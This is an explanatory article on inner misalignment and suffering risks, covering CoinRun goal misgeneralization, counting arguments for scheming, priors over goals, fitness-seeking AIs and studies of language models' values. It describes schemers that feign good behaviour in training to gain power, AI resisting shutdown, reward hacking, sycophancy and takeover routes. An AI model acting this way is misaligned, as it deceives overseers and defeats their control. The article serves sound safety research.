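# Inner misalignment and the risk of suffering on a vast scale

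## Inner misalignment and suffering risks: the basic ideas

Inner misalignment is a difference between the goal a trained AI system pursues and the objective its training optimised. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of far more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far. The first idea comes from machine learning researchers, and the second from writers on ethics and the long-term future. They are connected because a very capable AI system that ends up with a wrong goal might cause suffering on that scale, although some wrong goals would instead leave the world empty.

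### The training objective and the learned goal

Engineers train a modern AI system by choosing a score, such as points in a game or accuracy in predicting text, and running a learning algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network step by step to improve that score. They do not write out the system's behaviour line by line. The score is called the training objective. The learned goal is whatever the trained network itself pursues, to the extent that it pursues anything, and engineers do not enter it directly.

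Much of the vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well by a criterion it explicitly contains. A bottle cap, one of their examples, is designed to keep water in the bottle but has no goal of its own. A neural network can be like the cap, or it can be an optimizer. They call an optimizer produced by training a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" as the opposite of "meta", one level below instead of above). The criterion inside the network is the mesa-objective, and the criterion that training uses is the base objective.

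Outer alignment fails when the base objective doesn't capture what the programmers want. Inner alignment fails when the mesa-objective differs from the base objective, which can happen even when the base objective is exactly what the programmers wanted.

Inner misalignment is possible because training scores what a network does and has no direct hold on what the network is after. *The Inner Alignment Problem* (2019), a post by the same five authors, writes this as a pair of nested choices:

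θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the set of numbers inside the network, and π is its policy, the rule that turns situations into actions. Training picks the θ whose policy scores best on the base objective. The network arrives at that policy by maximising its own mesa-objective. Since the mesa-objective affects the score only through behaviour, two networks that behave alike in training get the same score even if their mesa-objectives differ. Evan Hubinger said in an interview on the podcast AXRP that which of them training produces then depends on inductive bias, a learning method's tendency towards some solutions among those that fit the data equally well. What the network learned early on may also matter, an effect called path dependence.

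### The CoinRun agent

An early demonstration used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the hazards competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

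The designers wanted the agent to get the coin, and the training objective rewarded exactly that, so the objective was outer aligned. But the agent seems to have learned a goal something like "go right", which had always led to the coin during training. If the designers had instead rewarded the agent for reaching the right-hand wall, an agent that ran to the wall would have learned what they rewarded, and the problem would have been outer misalignment.

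Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a wrong goal that fitted the training data. An agent that falls into the first pit has a different problem, because its skills have not carried over. To distinguish the two formally, they compare two probabilities of the path τ that an agent takes. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of τ if the agent is pursuing some reward function, averaged over the candidate functions. The second, p_dev(τ), is the probability of τ if the agent is a device following a fixed rule. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward in the new environment is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). They could compute this only in a small grid world, and they concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in anything larger.

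In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give a broader definition that applies to any learning system. They also require the system to be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They say the system need not represent a goal internally or "desire" anything, so their definition is about behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the CoinRun agent's goal was to move right or to reach something else, such as the end wall, by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going, which suggests that its goal was to move right. But the agent also had a critic, a component that estimates how much reward lies ahead and helps to train the part that acts. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates.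 One training run therefore produced two different proxies for the coin, which is a reason to be careful about describing a network as having a single learned goal.

An agent that runs right will often bump into a coin by accident, so the effect is less dramatic than if the agent never touched the coin. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, which fits the interpretation that the coin itself had little or no influence on the agent's behavior.

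When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became far better at pursuing it. However, this fix requires knowing which features to separate during training. It was easy to spot the coin and the right-hand end of the level as such a pair in CoinRun, but Langosco and colleagues note that complex environments are full of possible proxies.

The experiment does not show whether anything inside the agent searches for plans. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and in 2019 *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* described its argument as "still only speculative" in its conclusion. The CoinRun agent is still inner misaligned in the wider sense, which covers any difference between the learned goal and the training objective.

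### Suffering risk, extinction and disempowerment

An agent that runs past the coin in CoinRun scores zero, the lowest possible score, but some other environments allow negative scores. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated negative reward, though it could have avoided this by standing still. A capable agent with the wrong goal can therefore do worse than an incapable one. Writers on suffering risk are concerned with the same type of outcome for the world as a whole, one that is worse than nothing.

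The idea goes back to Brian Tomasik, whose essay *Risks of astronomical future suffering* (2011, though bibliographies differ on the date) argued that space colonisation would probably increase total suffering. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor credit Tomasik with more or less coining the term. They define s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", and they judge significance relative to expected future suffering. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) instead uses a fixed threshold of severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". This is easier to apply because it doesn't require a forecast of future suffering.

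Sotala and Gloor also classify outcomes by their overall balance of suffering and happiness. In an astronomical suffering outcome, only a fraction of the population suffers terribly, but the population is so large that their suffering exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, lives filled mostly with suffering outnumber mostly happy ones at some point. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, they outnumber them across all the lives that will ever exist. An astronomical suffering outcome is enough for an s-risk, even if the civilisation is otherwise flourishing.

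Suffering risk and existential risk therefore overlap only partly. Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers both the end of intelligent life from Earth and any drastic, permanent loss of its potential. Althaus and Gloor criticize this definition for lumping extinction together with vast suffering. They give the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. This would be an s-risk but hardly an existential catastrophe, since there would be ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one. An AI might also kill every human and then build nothing that feels, which would be extinction without an s-risk. If it instead went on to run great numbers of suffering minds, the outcome would be both.

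Another possibility is human disempowerment, the permanent loss of human control over the future. Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both name it as the danger if highly capable systems come to pursue wrong goals. Such a system might, for instance, prevent its operators from shutting it down. People could lose control and still live tolerable lives, while humans in control may permit enormous suffering, as they now do in factory farming. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, therefore holds that aligning AI with human intent is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks. These distinctions matter in practice because a measure that reduces one of these risks may increase another, as Knutsson (2025) points out in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*.

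### From a wrong goal to vast suffering

A wrong goal leads to suffering on this scale only if three conditions all hold: the AI has lasting power, minds that can suffer exist in large numbers, and the goal gives the AI a reason to cause or tolerate their suffering. The CoinRun agent meets none of them. It has no power outside the level, the monsters in the game feel nothing, and its goal of running right gives it no reason to hurt anyone.

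DiGiovanni argues that an AI with its own goals could gain lasting power. It would judge every plan by its current goals, including plans to change them, so it would tend to keep those goals and make sure its successors shared them. The first AI able to beat its rivals and shut out human interference could then fix the course of events for a very long time. This argument assumes that the AI has stable goals to begin with, and CoinRun, where the actor and the critic disagreed, is no evidence for that. Without lasting power, a system with a terrible goal could still do great harm, but people would have a chance to stop it and repair the damage.

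The scale of suffering is measured here against all the suffering in Earth's history, which a single planet would take a long time to exceed. Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates of up to 10^25 minds around a single star and tens of millions of galaxies within reach. With that many minds, total suffering would exceed Earth's even if only a tiny fraction of them had wretched lives. The minds might be humans, animals that someone spreads to other planets, or digital minds, which are computational processes that may have experiences, though whether they can suffer is disputed.

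Althaus and Gloor argue that an AI that places no value on avoiding suffering would accept it for the slightest benefit to its objectives. But indifference alone gives the AI no reason to build minds that suffer if minds that never suffer can do the same work just as efficiently.

Four kinds of goal could supply a reason:

- A goal that is almost right, a near miss, captures most of what humans value but contains an error that makes the outcome terrible.
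- A malicious goal puts a value on suffering itself, for instance because the AI picked up human vengefulness from its training data.
- A goal shaped by conflict leads an AI to threaten or inflict suffering in a struggle with other agents, whether as a tactic or out of spite, an intrinsic preference for frustrating what others want.
- An indifferent goal gives no weight to anyone's welfare, so that suffering arises as a by-product of whatever the AI builds or runs.

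Running right is an indifferent goal, and DiGiovanni expects most possible goals to be indifferent too, because few of them refer to suffering. He classifies suffering that arises as a by-product as an "incidental" s-risk, and the other three routes as "agential" s-risks, in which an agent causes the suffering on purpose. His third class, natural s-risks, doesn't require AI and includes the suffering of wild animals on other planets.

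A simple formula keeps the accounts. Let S be the amount of future suffering and let g run over the kinds of goal that an AI might end up with:

E[S] = Σ_g P(g) × E[S | g]

Expected suffering is the sum, over kinds of goal, of each kind's probability times the suffering expected from it, E[S | g]. The kinds must not overlap, or the sum counts some outcomes twice. The three conditions affect E[S | g], which is small if the goal's owner never gains lasting power, never has many minds within its reach, or has no use for their pain. The sum also includes goals that match the designers' intentions, since the designers may be cruel or indifferent to digital minds. It does not include happiness. Althaus and Gloor admit that many of the processes they fear could also produce pleasure, but the sum does not address the moral question of how far pleasure makes up for suffering.

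The most likely kind of goal does not necessarily contribute the most to expected suffering. Suppose, using invented numbers, that indifferent goals have a 20% chance of arising and would cause 1 unit of suffering on average, while near misses have a 0.1% chance and would cause 1,000 units. Indifferent goals then contribute 0.2 units to the expected total, and near misses contribute 1 unit, five times as much, despite being 200 times less likely.

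P(g) reflects the range of goals that training tends to produce. If repeated training runs produce much the same goal, nearly all of the probability falls on one or two terms, and the total depends on which terms those are. If the goals vary widely, the probability is spread over more terms, so no single kind of goal is certain to arise, but a rare and terrible kind is also harder to rule out.

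## How training selects one goal among many

The simplest way to estimate P(g), the probability that training produces a given kind of goal, is to count the goals that would earn a high score. In the original CoinRun levels, an agent that wanted to get the coin, run right or touch the end wall would have scored equally well, and the designers intended only one of these goals. If training selects among high-scoring goals more or less at random, it will probably select one the designers did not intend.

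### The counting argument

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of counting arguments. They start with a space that contains many more Xs than Ys and conclude that an X is much more likely, unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) applies the argument to schemers, AIs that understand how their training works and perform well in it to gain power later.

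Carlsmith's example is a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins during an episode, roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to do well. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score highly. Its goal could be gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as filling the future with paperclips, staples or happiness, because any of these would give it a reason to collect coins now and wait. There are therefore "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring models of other kinds and, other things equal, training should produce a schemer. This argument assumes that scheming is a good way to gain power, which Carlsmith examines separately.

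He calls this the strict counting argument, and he has doubts about it. It works if gradient descent, which adjusts the network's numbers a little at a time, is equally likely to reach any individual high-scoring model. But gradient descent may favour some classes of model over others. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants is a poor guide to where he had dinner.

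Carlsmith also gives a toy calculation in which there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can halve the set of goals still in play. Then 100 extra steps are enough to cancel the schemers' advantage, and a very large training run might have more than a million steps (a figure he got informally from a friend). The extra steps help only if something about schemers lowers their reward. If a schemer behaves exactly as well as an honest model, further steps that score behaviour can't select against it.

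The version that persuades Carlsmith is one he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that a great many goals would lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this argument is informal and unprincipled. Taking many other considerations into account too, he estimates that if current methods produced a coherently goal-directed model that was somewhat better than human and understood its situation, there would be about a 25% chance that it was a schemer.

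### The comparison with overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply by applying the same reasoning to a case where the answer is known. Trained networks usually generalise, but by that reasoning they should overfit, which means memorising their training examples and failing on new ones. There would be "more" networks that overfit, because they can do almost anything on new examples, while a network that generalises has to do something fairly specific.

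Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 sample problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. The number of input-output rules that get all 992 samples right has about 430 million digits, and practically all of those rules give wrong answers on other problems. The network still learned to add, even though networks are able to overfit. As evidence that they can, Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit the training data and fail on other data. These "poisoned" networks were right less than 53% of the time on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. They often lay close to the network that ordinary training found, which was right 98.5% of the time.

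Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. The rule works for the faces of a die, but only because people make dice to land on each face equally often. If one applies it instead to every orientation in which a die could come to rest, it implies that dice will often end up balanced on a corner.

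Belrose and Pope's second objection is about what a goal is. Counting goals makes more sense if an AI has something like a slot for its goal, separate from the machinery that pursues it, so that one could replace coins with paperclips and leave the rest unchanged. They think this design is inefficient, because a system with a swappable goal has to keep information that is useless for its present task. They regard goals as a way of describing patterns of behaviour, and would rather predict the behaviour from the training data. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

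Evan Hubinger replied in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay that the overfitting comparison counts functions, the rules that turn inputs into outputs, when it should count the settings of a network's internal numbers. Simple functions correspond to far more settings than complicated ones, so a count of settings predicts that networks will generalise. Steven Byrnes argued in another comment that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, because a short specification leaves some bits free and each way of filling them in is another item to count.

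The overfitting comparison refutes the strict argument in its crudest form, where every function is equally likely. It is less informative about which of several generalisations a network will learn. Running right worked on every CoinRun level of the kind used in training, so testing on new levels of that kind couldn't have revealed the problem. Belrose and Pope accept that it is an open question which patterns from training will dominate in unfamiliar situations, and a system could behave terribly in those situations without having a goal slot.

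### Weighing the goals

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the number of goals with a preference for some over others:

P(goal | data) ∝ P(data | goal) × P(goal)

Here P(data | goal) is the probability that a system with this goal would behave in the way that training rewards. P(goal) is the prior, the weight the learning method gives the goal before training, and it represents the method's inductive bias. The symbol ∝ means that the products of these two terms are scaled to add up to 1 across all goals. When several goals fit the training data perfectly, P(data | goal) is 1 for all of them, so any difference in their final probabilities comes from the prior.

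A common assumption is that simpler goals have more prior weight. A goal that takes K bits to describe has weight 2^−K, so each extra bit halves its weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intended goal takes 20 bits and a proxy such as "go right" takes 17. Suppose also that there are 1,024 deceptive goals, each of which would lead a system to behave perfectly in training for the sake of something else. Together, the deceptive goals have 1,024 (2^10) times the weight of one of them.

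| Goals | Bits each | Number of goals | Total weight | Weight relative to the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 20 | 1 | 2^−20 | 1 |
| Proxy | 17 | 1 | 2^−17 | 8 |
| Deceptive goals, if they take 32 bits | 32 | 1,024 | 2^−22 | 1/4 |
| Deceptive goals, if they take 26 bits | 26 | 1,024 | 2^−16 | 16 |

Training is 8 times as likely to select the proxy as the intended goal, although there is only one of each. If the deceptive goals take 32 bits, training has about a 3% chance of selecting one of them and an 86% chance of selecting the proxy. If they take 26 bits, the chance of selecting a deceptive goal rises to 64%. The number of deceptive goals is the same in both cases, so knowing it isn't enough to tell which case applies to a training run.

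More data can make the proxy less likely. Once Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a few training levels, running right stopped fitting the data, so its P(data | goal) fell sharply. If it fell to zero in the example, the intended goal would have an 80% chance against 32-bit deceptive goals, but only about 6% against 26-bit ones. Moving the coin doesn't count against the deceptive goals, because a system trying to look good will get the coin wherever it is.

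Much therefore depends on the six bits between 26 and 32. A schemer has to work out that good performance serves its goal and look for chances to defect, and Carlsmith thinks this reasoning could take extra parameters and time. But *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* raises the possibility that a relatively short piece of added code could turn any benign hypothesis into a treacherous one. A system that predicts human text already has to model people who plan and pursue goals, so it may be able to reuse that machinery with little extra description length.

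The length of a description also depends on the programming language. Theorists often ignore this because changing the language adds at most a constant, but Carlsmith points out that such constants may matter here. In the example, a constant of six bits is enough to reverse the answer. In practice, the outcome depends on which goals a particular network can represent compactly. For a language model, these may include the goals of characters it has already learned from human text.

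### Whether gradient descent follows the prior

Bayes' rule describes an ideal learner, and gradient descent doesn't explicitly calculate any of these probabilities. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested how closely it comes to the same result (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of examples for each step). They defined the prior P(f) of a function f as the probability of getting f by setting all of a network's numbers at random. After training on a dataset S, the Bayesian probability is

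P_B(f | S) = P(S | f) P(f) / P(S)

P(S | f) is 1 if the function gets every training example right and 0 otherwise. So P_B is the distribution that results from repeatedly setting the network's parameters at random and keeping only the networks that fit the data.

In one experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a small network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images, and repeated the training a million times from different random starting points. They stopped each run when the network got every training image right, then recorded its answers on another 100 images. Of the 2^100 (about 10^30) possible patterns of answers, a few tens accounted for 90% of the runs. They then estimated P_B with an approximation that treats the network as extremely wide, because finding networks that fit 10,000 images by chance would take far too long. The same few patterns dominated,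 and each pattern's P_B was usually within a factor of ten of its probability under training. For comparison, the average probability across all possible patterns is about 10^−30.

The agreement held, more or less closely, for other types of network, other variants of gradient descent, and tasks such as classifying film reviews. High-probability patterns also tended to be simple and have few errors. Mingard and colleagues conclude that most of the inductive bias is present before training begins. Gradient descent adds smaller effects, which depend on settings such as the batch size.

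As Carlsmith understands it, a theoretical result called the Levin bound caps a function's probability under this prior at about 2^−K times a constant. He suspects the bound is close to trivial, since anyone who already knows the distribution can easily encode the likely functions. He finds the experiments, which use practical measures of complexity, more informative.

These experiments didn't test goals. They used small networks that chose between two answers, and the extra images came from the same collection as the training images. An advanced system that has learned a wrong goal would differ from an aligned one mainly in situations unlike its training, which Mingard and colleagues didn't examine. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), gradient descent would sample from the Bayesian distribution if its random noise stayed constant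 over training, was equally strong in every direction and had exactly the right overall size, but real training needn't meet these conditions. The Bayesian formula is best treated as a first approximation, and nobody has measured its accuracy for goals in large models with experiments like these.

### Capable agents that score well whatever their goal

A stronger claim than the counting argument's is that, past a certain level of ability, training no longer selects between goals. For a weak agent, the reward R(c, g) earned in training depends on both its capability c and its goal g. But a very capable agent that knows it is in training will realise that a low score would lead the developers, or the training algorithm, to change it, so it will aim for the maximum score whatever its goal is. R then no longer depends on g, so the gradient with respect to the goal is zero, and training keeps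 improving the agent's abilities while leaving its goal to chance.

As stated, this claim is too general, because it can't apply to an agent that cares only about the present episode. If such an agent wants to make paperclips, it gains nothing by collecting coins to preserve that goal for later, so it will make them and training will penalise it. The claim applies only to agents that care about what happens after the episode and expect to get enough power later to make the wait worthwhile. Carlsmith adds that waiting would also have to achieve more than pursuing their goal directly.

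Playing along with training must also protect the agent's goal, but it may leave the goal free to drift. If training exerts no pressure on the goal, small changes could turn a desire for paperclips into a desire for staples. Carlsmith, who credits Katja Grace with this objection, thinks that an agent that foresaw such a change would have no reason to play along unless it could cooperate with its successors. It might tolerate a milder change. For example, an agent that wanted paperclips could accept a successor that wanted blue ones, since those are still paperclips.

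A schemer also has to work out why a good score serves its hidden goal, which takes computation that an agent with a more direct motive can use on the task. R(c, g) would then be slightly lower for schemers, and over a long training run a slight difference could be enough to select against them. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs whatever schemers gain from having simpler goals, and he suggests that developers could increase it, for instance by putting models under more time pressure. But he acknowledges that it may be too small to matter next to other influences on training.

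Before an agent understands that it is in training, training pushes against a wrong goal that loses reward, as it did in CoinRun once the coin's position varied. Developers can use this period to shape the goal, but they need some way to tell when it ends.

Even where the gradient really is zero, the possible goals need not be equally likely. In the Bayesian formula, a zero gradient means that P(data | goal) is the same for all the goals in question, so their relative probabilities are just their prior weights, which may be very unequal. Developers do lose the ability to correct the goal by rewarding better behaviour, which is bad, but the goal could still fall within a narrow range.

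### Path dependence and repeated runs

The Bayesian picture includes only the data and the prior, so it leaves out path dependence, which Hubinger classes as high or low. If path dependence is low, training ends up in much the same place whatever happened early on, and one can predict the result by comparing finished models on reward, simplicity and speed. An early accident may persist if path dependence is high, so one has to follow how training unfolds.

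Carlsmith describes two such paths to scheming. A model might pick up an ambitious long-term goal early in training because pursuing it happens to produce a good score, then start to protect that goal once it understands its situation. Alternatively, the model might still have an imperfect goal when it comes to understand its situation, and gradient descent might then make the smallest change that gives a perfect score. Since so many goals would motivate scheming, one of them may be closer to the model's current goal than the intended goal is. However, gradient descent moves in small steps that each have to improve the score, and there may be no series of such steps that leads to a schemer.

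If developers train the same kind of system many times, changing only the random starting numbers and the order of the data, the runs may learn different things early on. These differences should disappear with further training if path dependence is low, but persist and lead to different goals if it is high. However, a highly path-dependent process can still produce the same goal every time if the data make the same things easy to learn, so that every run learns them first. A process with no path dependence can also produce varied goals if the prior spreads its weight over many of them.

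The invented numbers from before illustrate the second exception. Suppose each run draws its goal independently from the Bayesian distribution, so early learning has no influence. With 32-bit deceptive goals, two runs would end up with the same goal about 76% of the time, nearly always the proxy. With 26-bit deceptive goals, the figure would be only about 10%, because most runs would end up with one of 1,024 different goals. So a wide range of goals doesn't prove that path dependence is high. A better test would be to save several partly trained networks and continue training each one many times. If runs that share a starting network resemble each other more than they resemble the other runs, early learning has influenced the outcome.

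The digit experiment by Mingard and colleagues is evidence of a narrow range of outcomes, since a million runs gave mostly the same few tens of patterns. Epoch-wise double descent, which Carlsmith mentions, is also evidence of low path dependence. A network may fit its training data perfectly but do badly on new examples, then improve on them if training continues. In that case the early solution didn't become fixed. But neither result involves a system that understands its training and tries to influence it, which is the starting point of Carlsmith's paths to scheming.

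*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* discusses using repeated runs as a safeguard. Researchers would train, say, 100 versions of a system, let it act only when all the versions agree, and ask for human feedback otherwise. If at least one version is always right and has no harmful aims, the others can block the group from acting but can't make it do anything harmful. This guarantee fails if the range of goals is narrow and the common goal is wrong, because all 100 versions may then agree on the same mistake.

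### The behavioural selection model

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, a way to predict which motivations will survive training. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, presents the basics as a graph of causes and effects. The graph starts with a cognitive pattern, a part of the AI's thinking that drives its actions. Those actions have consequences, such as a finished task, a pleased user or a high reward. Reward affects which patterns training strengthens, and one possible consequence at the end of the chain is that the pattern itself influences what the AI does in deployment. The model predicts that the patterns most likely to have this influence are the ones whose actions during training do most to bring it about.

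Three kinds of pattern do well by this standard. Fitness-seekers pursue the influence itself, or something just before it in the chain, such as reward. Schemers pursue influence as a means to almost any long-term goal. Kludges, the post's term for the third kind, are collections of separate motives that together happened to earn a high score in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that passes the known tests and does nothing else. In the ideal case, all three behave the same during training, so selection on behaviour can't separate them. The prior then determines which one results, as it did with the goals that fitted the data equally well.

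Fitness-seekers have some advantages in training. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a 2026 analysis from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes their goals as simple and applicable across many kinds of training. A kludge needs a new motive whenever its old ones stop earning reward, while the goal of getting reward still applies. Fitness-seekers also don't need to reason, as schemers do, from a distant goal to the task at hand. Different training runs might therefore converge on fitness-seeking, while schemers from different runs could have very different final goals. In the counting argument, however, reward-seeking is one of the few specific goals that schemers outnumber, which favors schemers. Nobody knows how much weight each of these considerations should get.

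Redwood Research sees signs of fitness-seeking in current models, which sometimes train on test data or play down problems in their work to score well, though it calls the pattern still somewhat incoherent. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that such cheating could equally come from a kludge, or from a schemer that plays along, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. A competent reward-seeker that later gained new powers would look for new ways to get reward, perhaps including manipulation or a takeover, whereas a kludge probably wouldn't pursue such unfamiliar strategies very well.

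### The risks from fitness-seekers

In Redwood Research's view, fitness-seekers are safer than schemers in several ways. Developers could often give them what they want at little expense. They are also selfish from one task to the next, so a system that cares only about its reward for the current task would readily report another copy of itself to earn that reward. And because they can't hold out for a later opportunity, they are likely to misbehave early enough for people to notice. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such a goal to hunger, which evolved because it helped people survive and reproduce, and which is fairly easy to satisfy. The danger arises when the AI can best get what it wants by escaping its developers' control.

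Redwood Research nevertheless describes four ways in which fitness-seekers could lead to human disempowerment:

- They may do work that only looks good. A system that cares about passing checks has no reason to do well where nobody can check, and much research on AI safety is hard to check.
- Their goals may change during deployment. A single copy could adopt an ambitious goal, perhaps because someone gave it an ambitious task, and pass it on to other copies through shared memory or messages.
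- Other people or AIs may buy their help. If a fitness-seeker is cheap for its developers to satisfy, it is also cheap for anyone else who wants to use it against them.
- They may seize control to guarantee their reward. For a sufficiently capable system, taking over could be the most reliable way to get even a modest reward.

Redwood Research calls its analysis speculative, and there are objections to each part. A model may do poor work on hard problems because it never received useful feedback on them or isn't trying very hard, and neither explanation requires fitness-seeking. The selfishness that makes fitness-seekers comparatively safe also makes the takeover scenario harder to bring about, since a system that acts for the sake of a single short task can't do much alone. Redwood Research expects very capable systems to find some way to pool their efforts, but the behaviour of present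 models provides little evidence either way. Early warning signs also help little if developers continue despite them, or if a schemer has been posing as a fitness-seeker.

For suffering risks, the possibility that the goal changes matters most. A pure reward-seeker has an indifferent goal, so if training converged on reward-seeking, most of the probability in P(g) would fall on indifferent goals, and deliberate cruelty would mainly come from whoever else gained control of the system. But that holds only while the goal stays the same. Redwood Research's example of a stray trait that spread in deployment is the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X.

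The behavioural selection model leaves out such changes. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges this and says that an AI's reflection on its own aims might be the main cause of its motivations. It compares AIs to people, whose motives owe much to culture as well as to natural selection. If AIs come to keep memories, learn continually and exchange ideas, the goals they have at the end of training may be only a starting point.

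## Do today's language models end up with similar values?

Several companies have trained large language models separately, so comparing these models gives a rough idea of how much the goals produced by training vary. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. In post-training, developers reward it for answering as a helpful assistant. If this kind of training tends to produce similar goals, models from different companies should make similar choices. The comparison is imperfect because the companies use much of the same text, so any agreement may come from the shared data rather than from a general tendency of training.

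### Preferences over outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeated each question with the options in both orders, then fitted a formula in which the value a model puts on an outcome varies randomly around an average:

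P(x ≻ y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

P(x ≻ y) is the probability that the model picks x over y, μ is an outcome's average value (its utility), σ² is the variance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average value is 1 point higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model picks x about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of random triples of outcomes formed a cycle, where a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

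Preferences also became more alike with scale. Mazeika and colleagues compared the models' lists of utilities by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists are proportional and near 0 if they are unrelated. The similarity rose with the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, across different families of model. They call this utility convergence and suspect it comes from overlapping pre-training data.

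Some of the agreement is unsurprising, because the outcomes include receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, which almost anyone would rank the same way. Weaker models choose less consistently, and this noise may make their preferences look less alike than they are.

The rankings are mixed news for safety. Larger models gave lower ranks to gaining power by coercion, but also to futures in which their own values had changed. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, which its developers surely didn't intend.

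In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt that such rankings amount to values. They argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that a better test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had a language model write less and more attractive versions, making seven versions of each outcome. They then had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should never choose an outcome less often when the outcome improves. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met this standard, with and without time to reason before answering.

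| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model did worse than the middle one with or without it. The test is strict in that one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure, but a model that chooses every version equally often still passes. These results don't contradict the low rate of cycles in the original list, but they suggest that two models could agree on that list and still disagree when the outcomes change slightly.

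### Choices between real tasks

A choice between imaginary outcomes has no consequences for the model, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models from ten providers start work on whichever task they chose. The researchers use "preference" to mean only a stable tendency to choose one kind of task over another, and they make no claim about feelings.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues had the models choose which of two questions to answer. The questions were drawn from ten categories, such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgements, and the researchers ranked the categories for each model. The rank correlation between models, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was typically about 0.79. When the models chose between professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy, it was only about 0.5 to 0.6, and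 for several pairs of models it was near zero or slightly negative. Models tended to agree more with others of similar strength.

With so few categories to rank, a handful of shared likes and dislikes can produce a high correlation. Nearly every model's favourite category was the reflective questions that Wang and colleagues had built from the models' own free writing, and all 20 models avoided product recommendations and ethical judgements.

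All 20 models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The average effect was large enough that, other things equal, a model would choose the alternative about 86% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is a hidden form of sycophancy, left over from training on human approval. If so, similar training has given models from many companies the same unintended tendency. But the researchers had no access to the models before post-training, so they couldn't test where any of the preferences came from.

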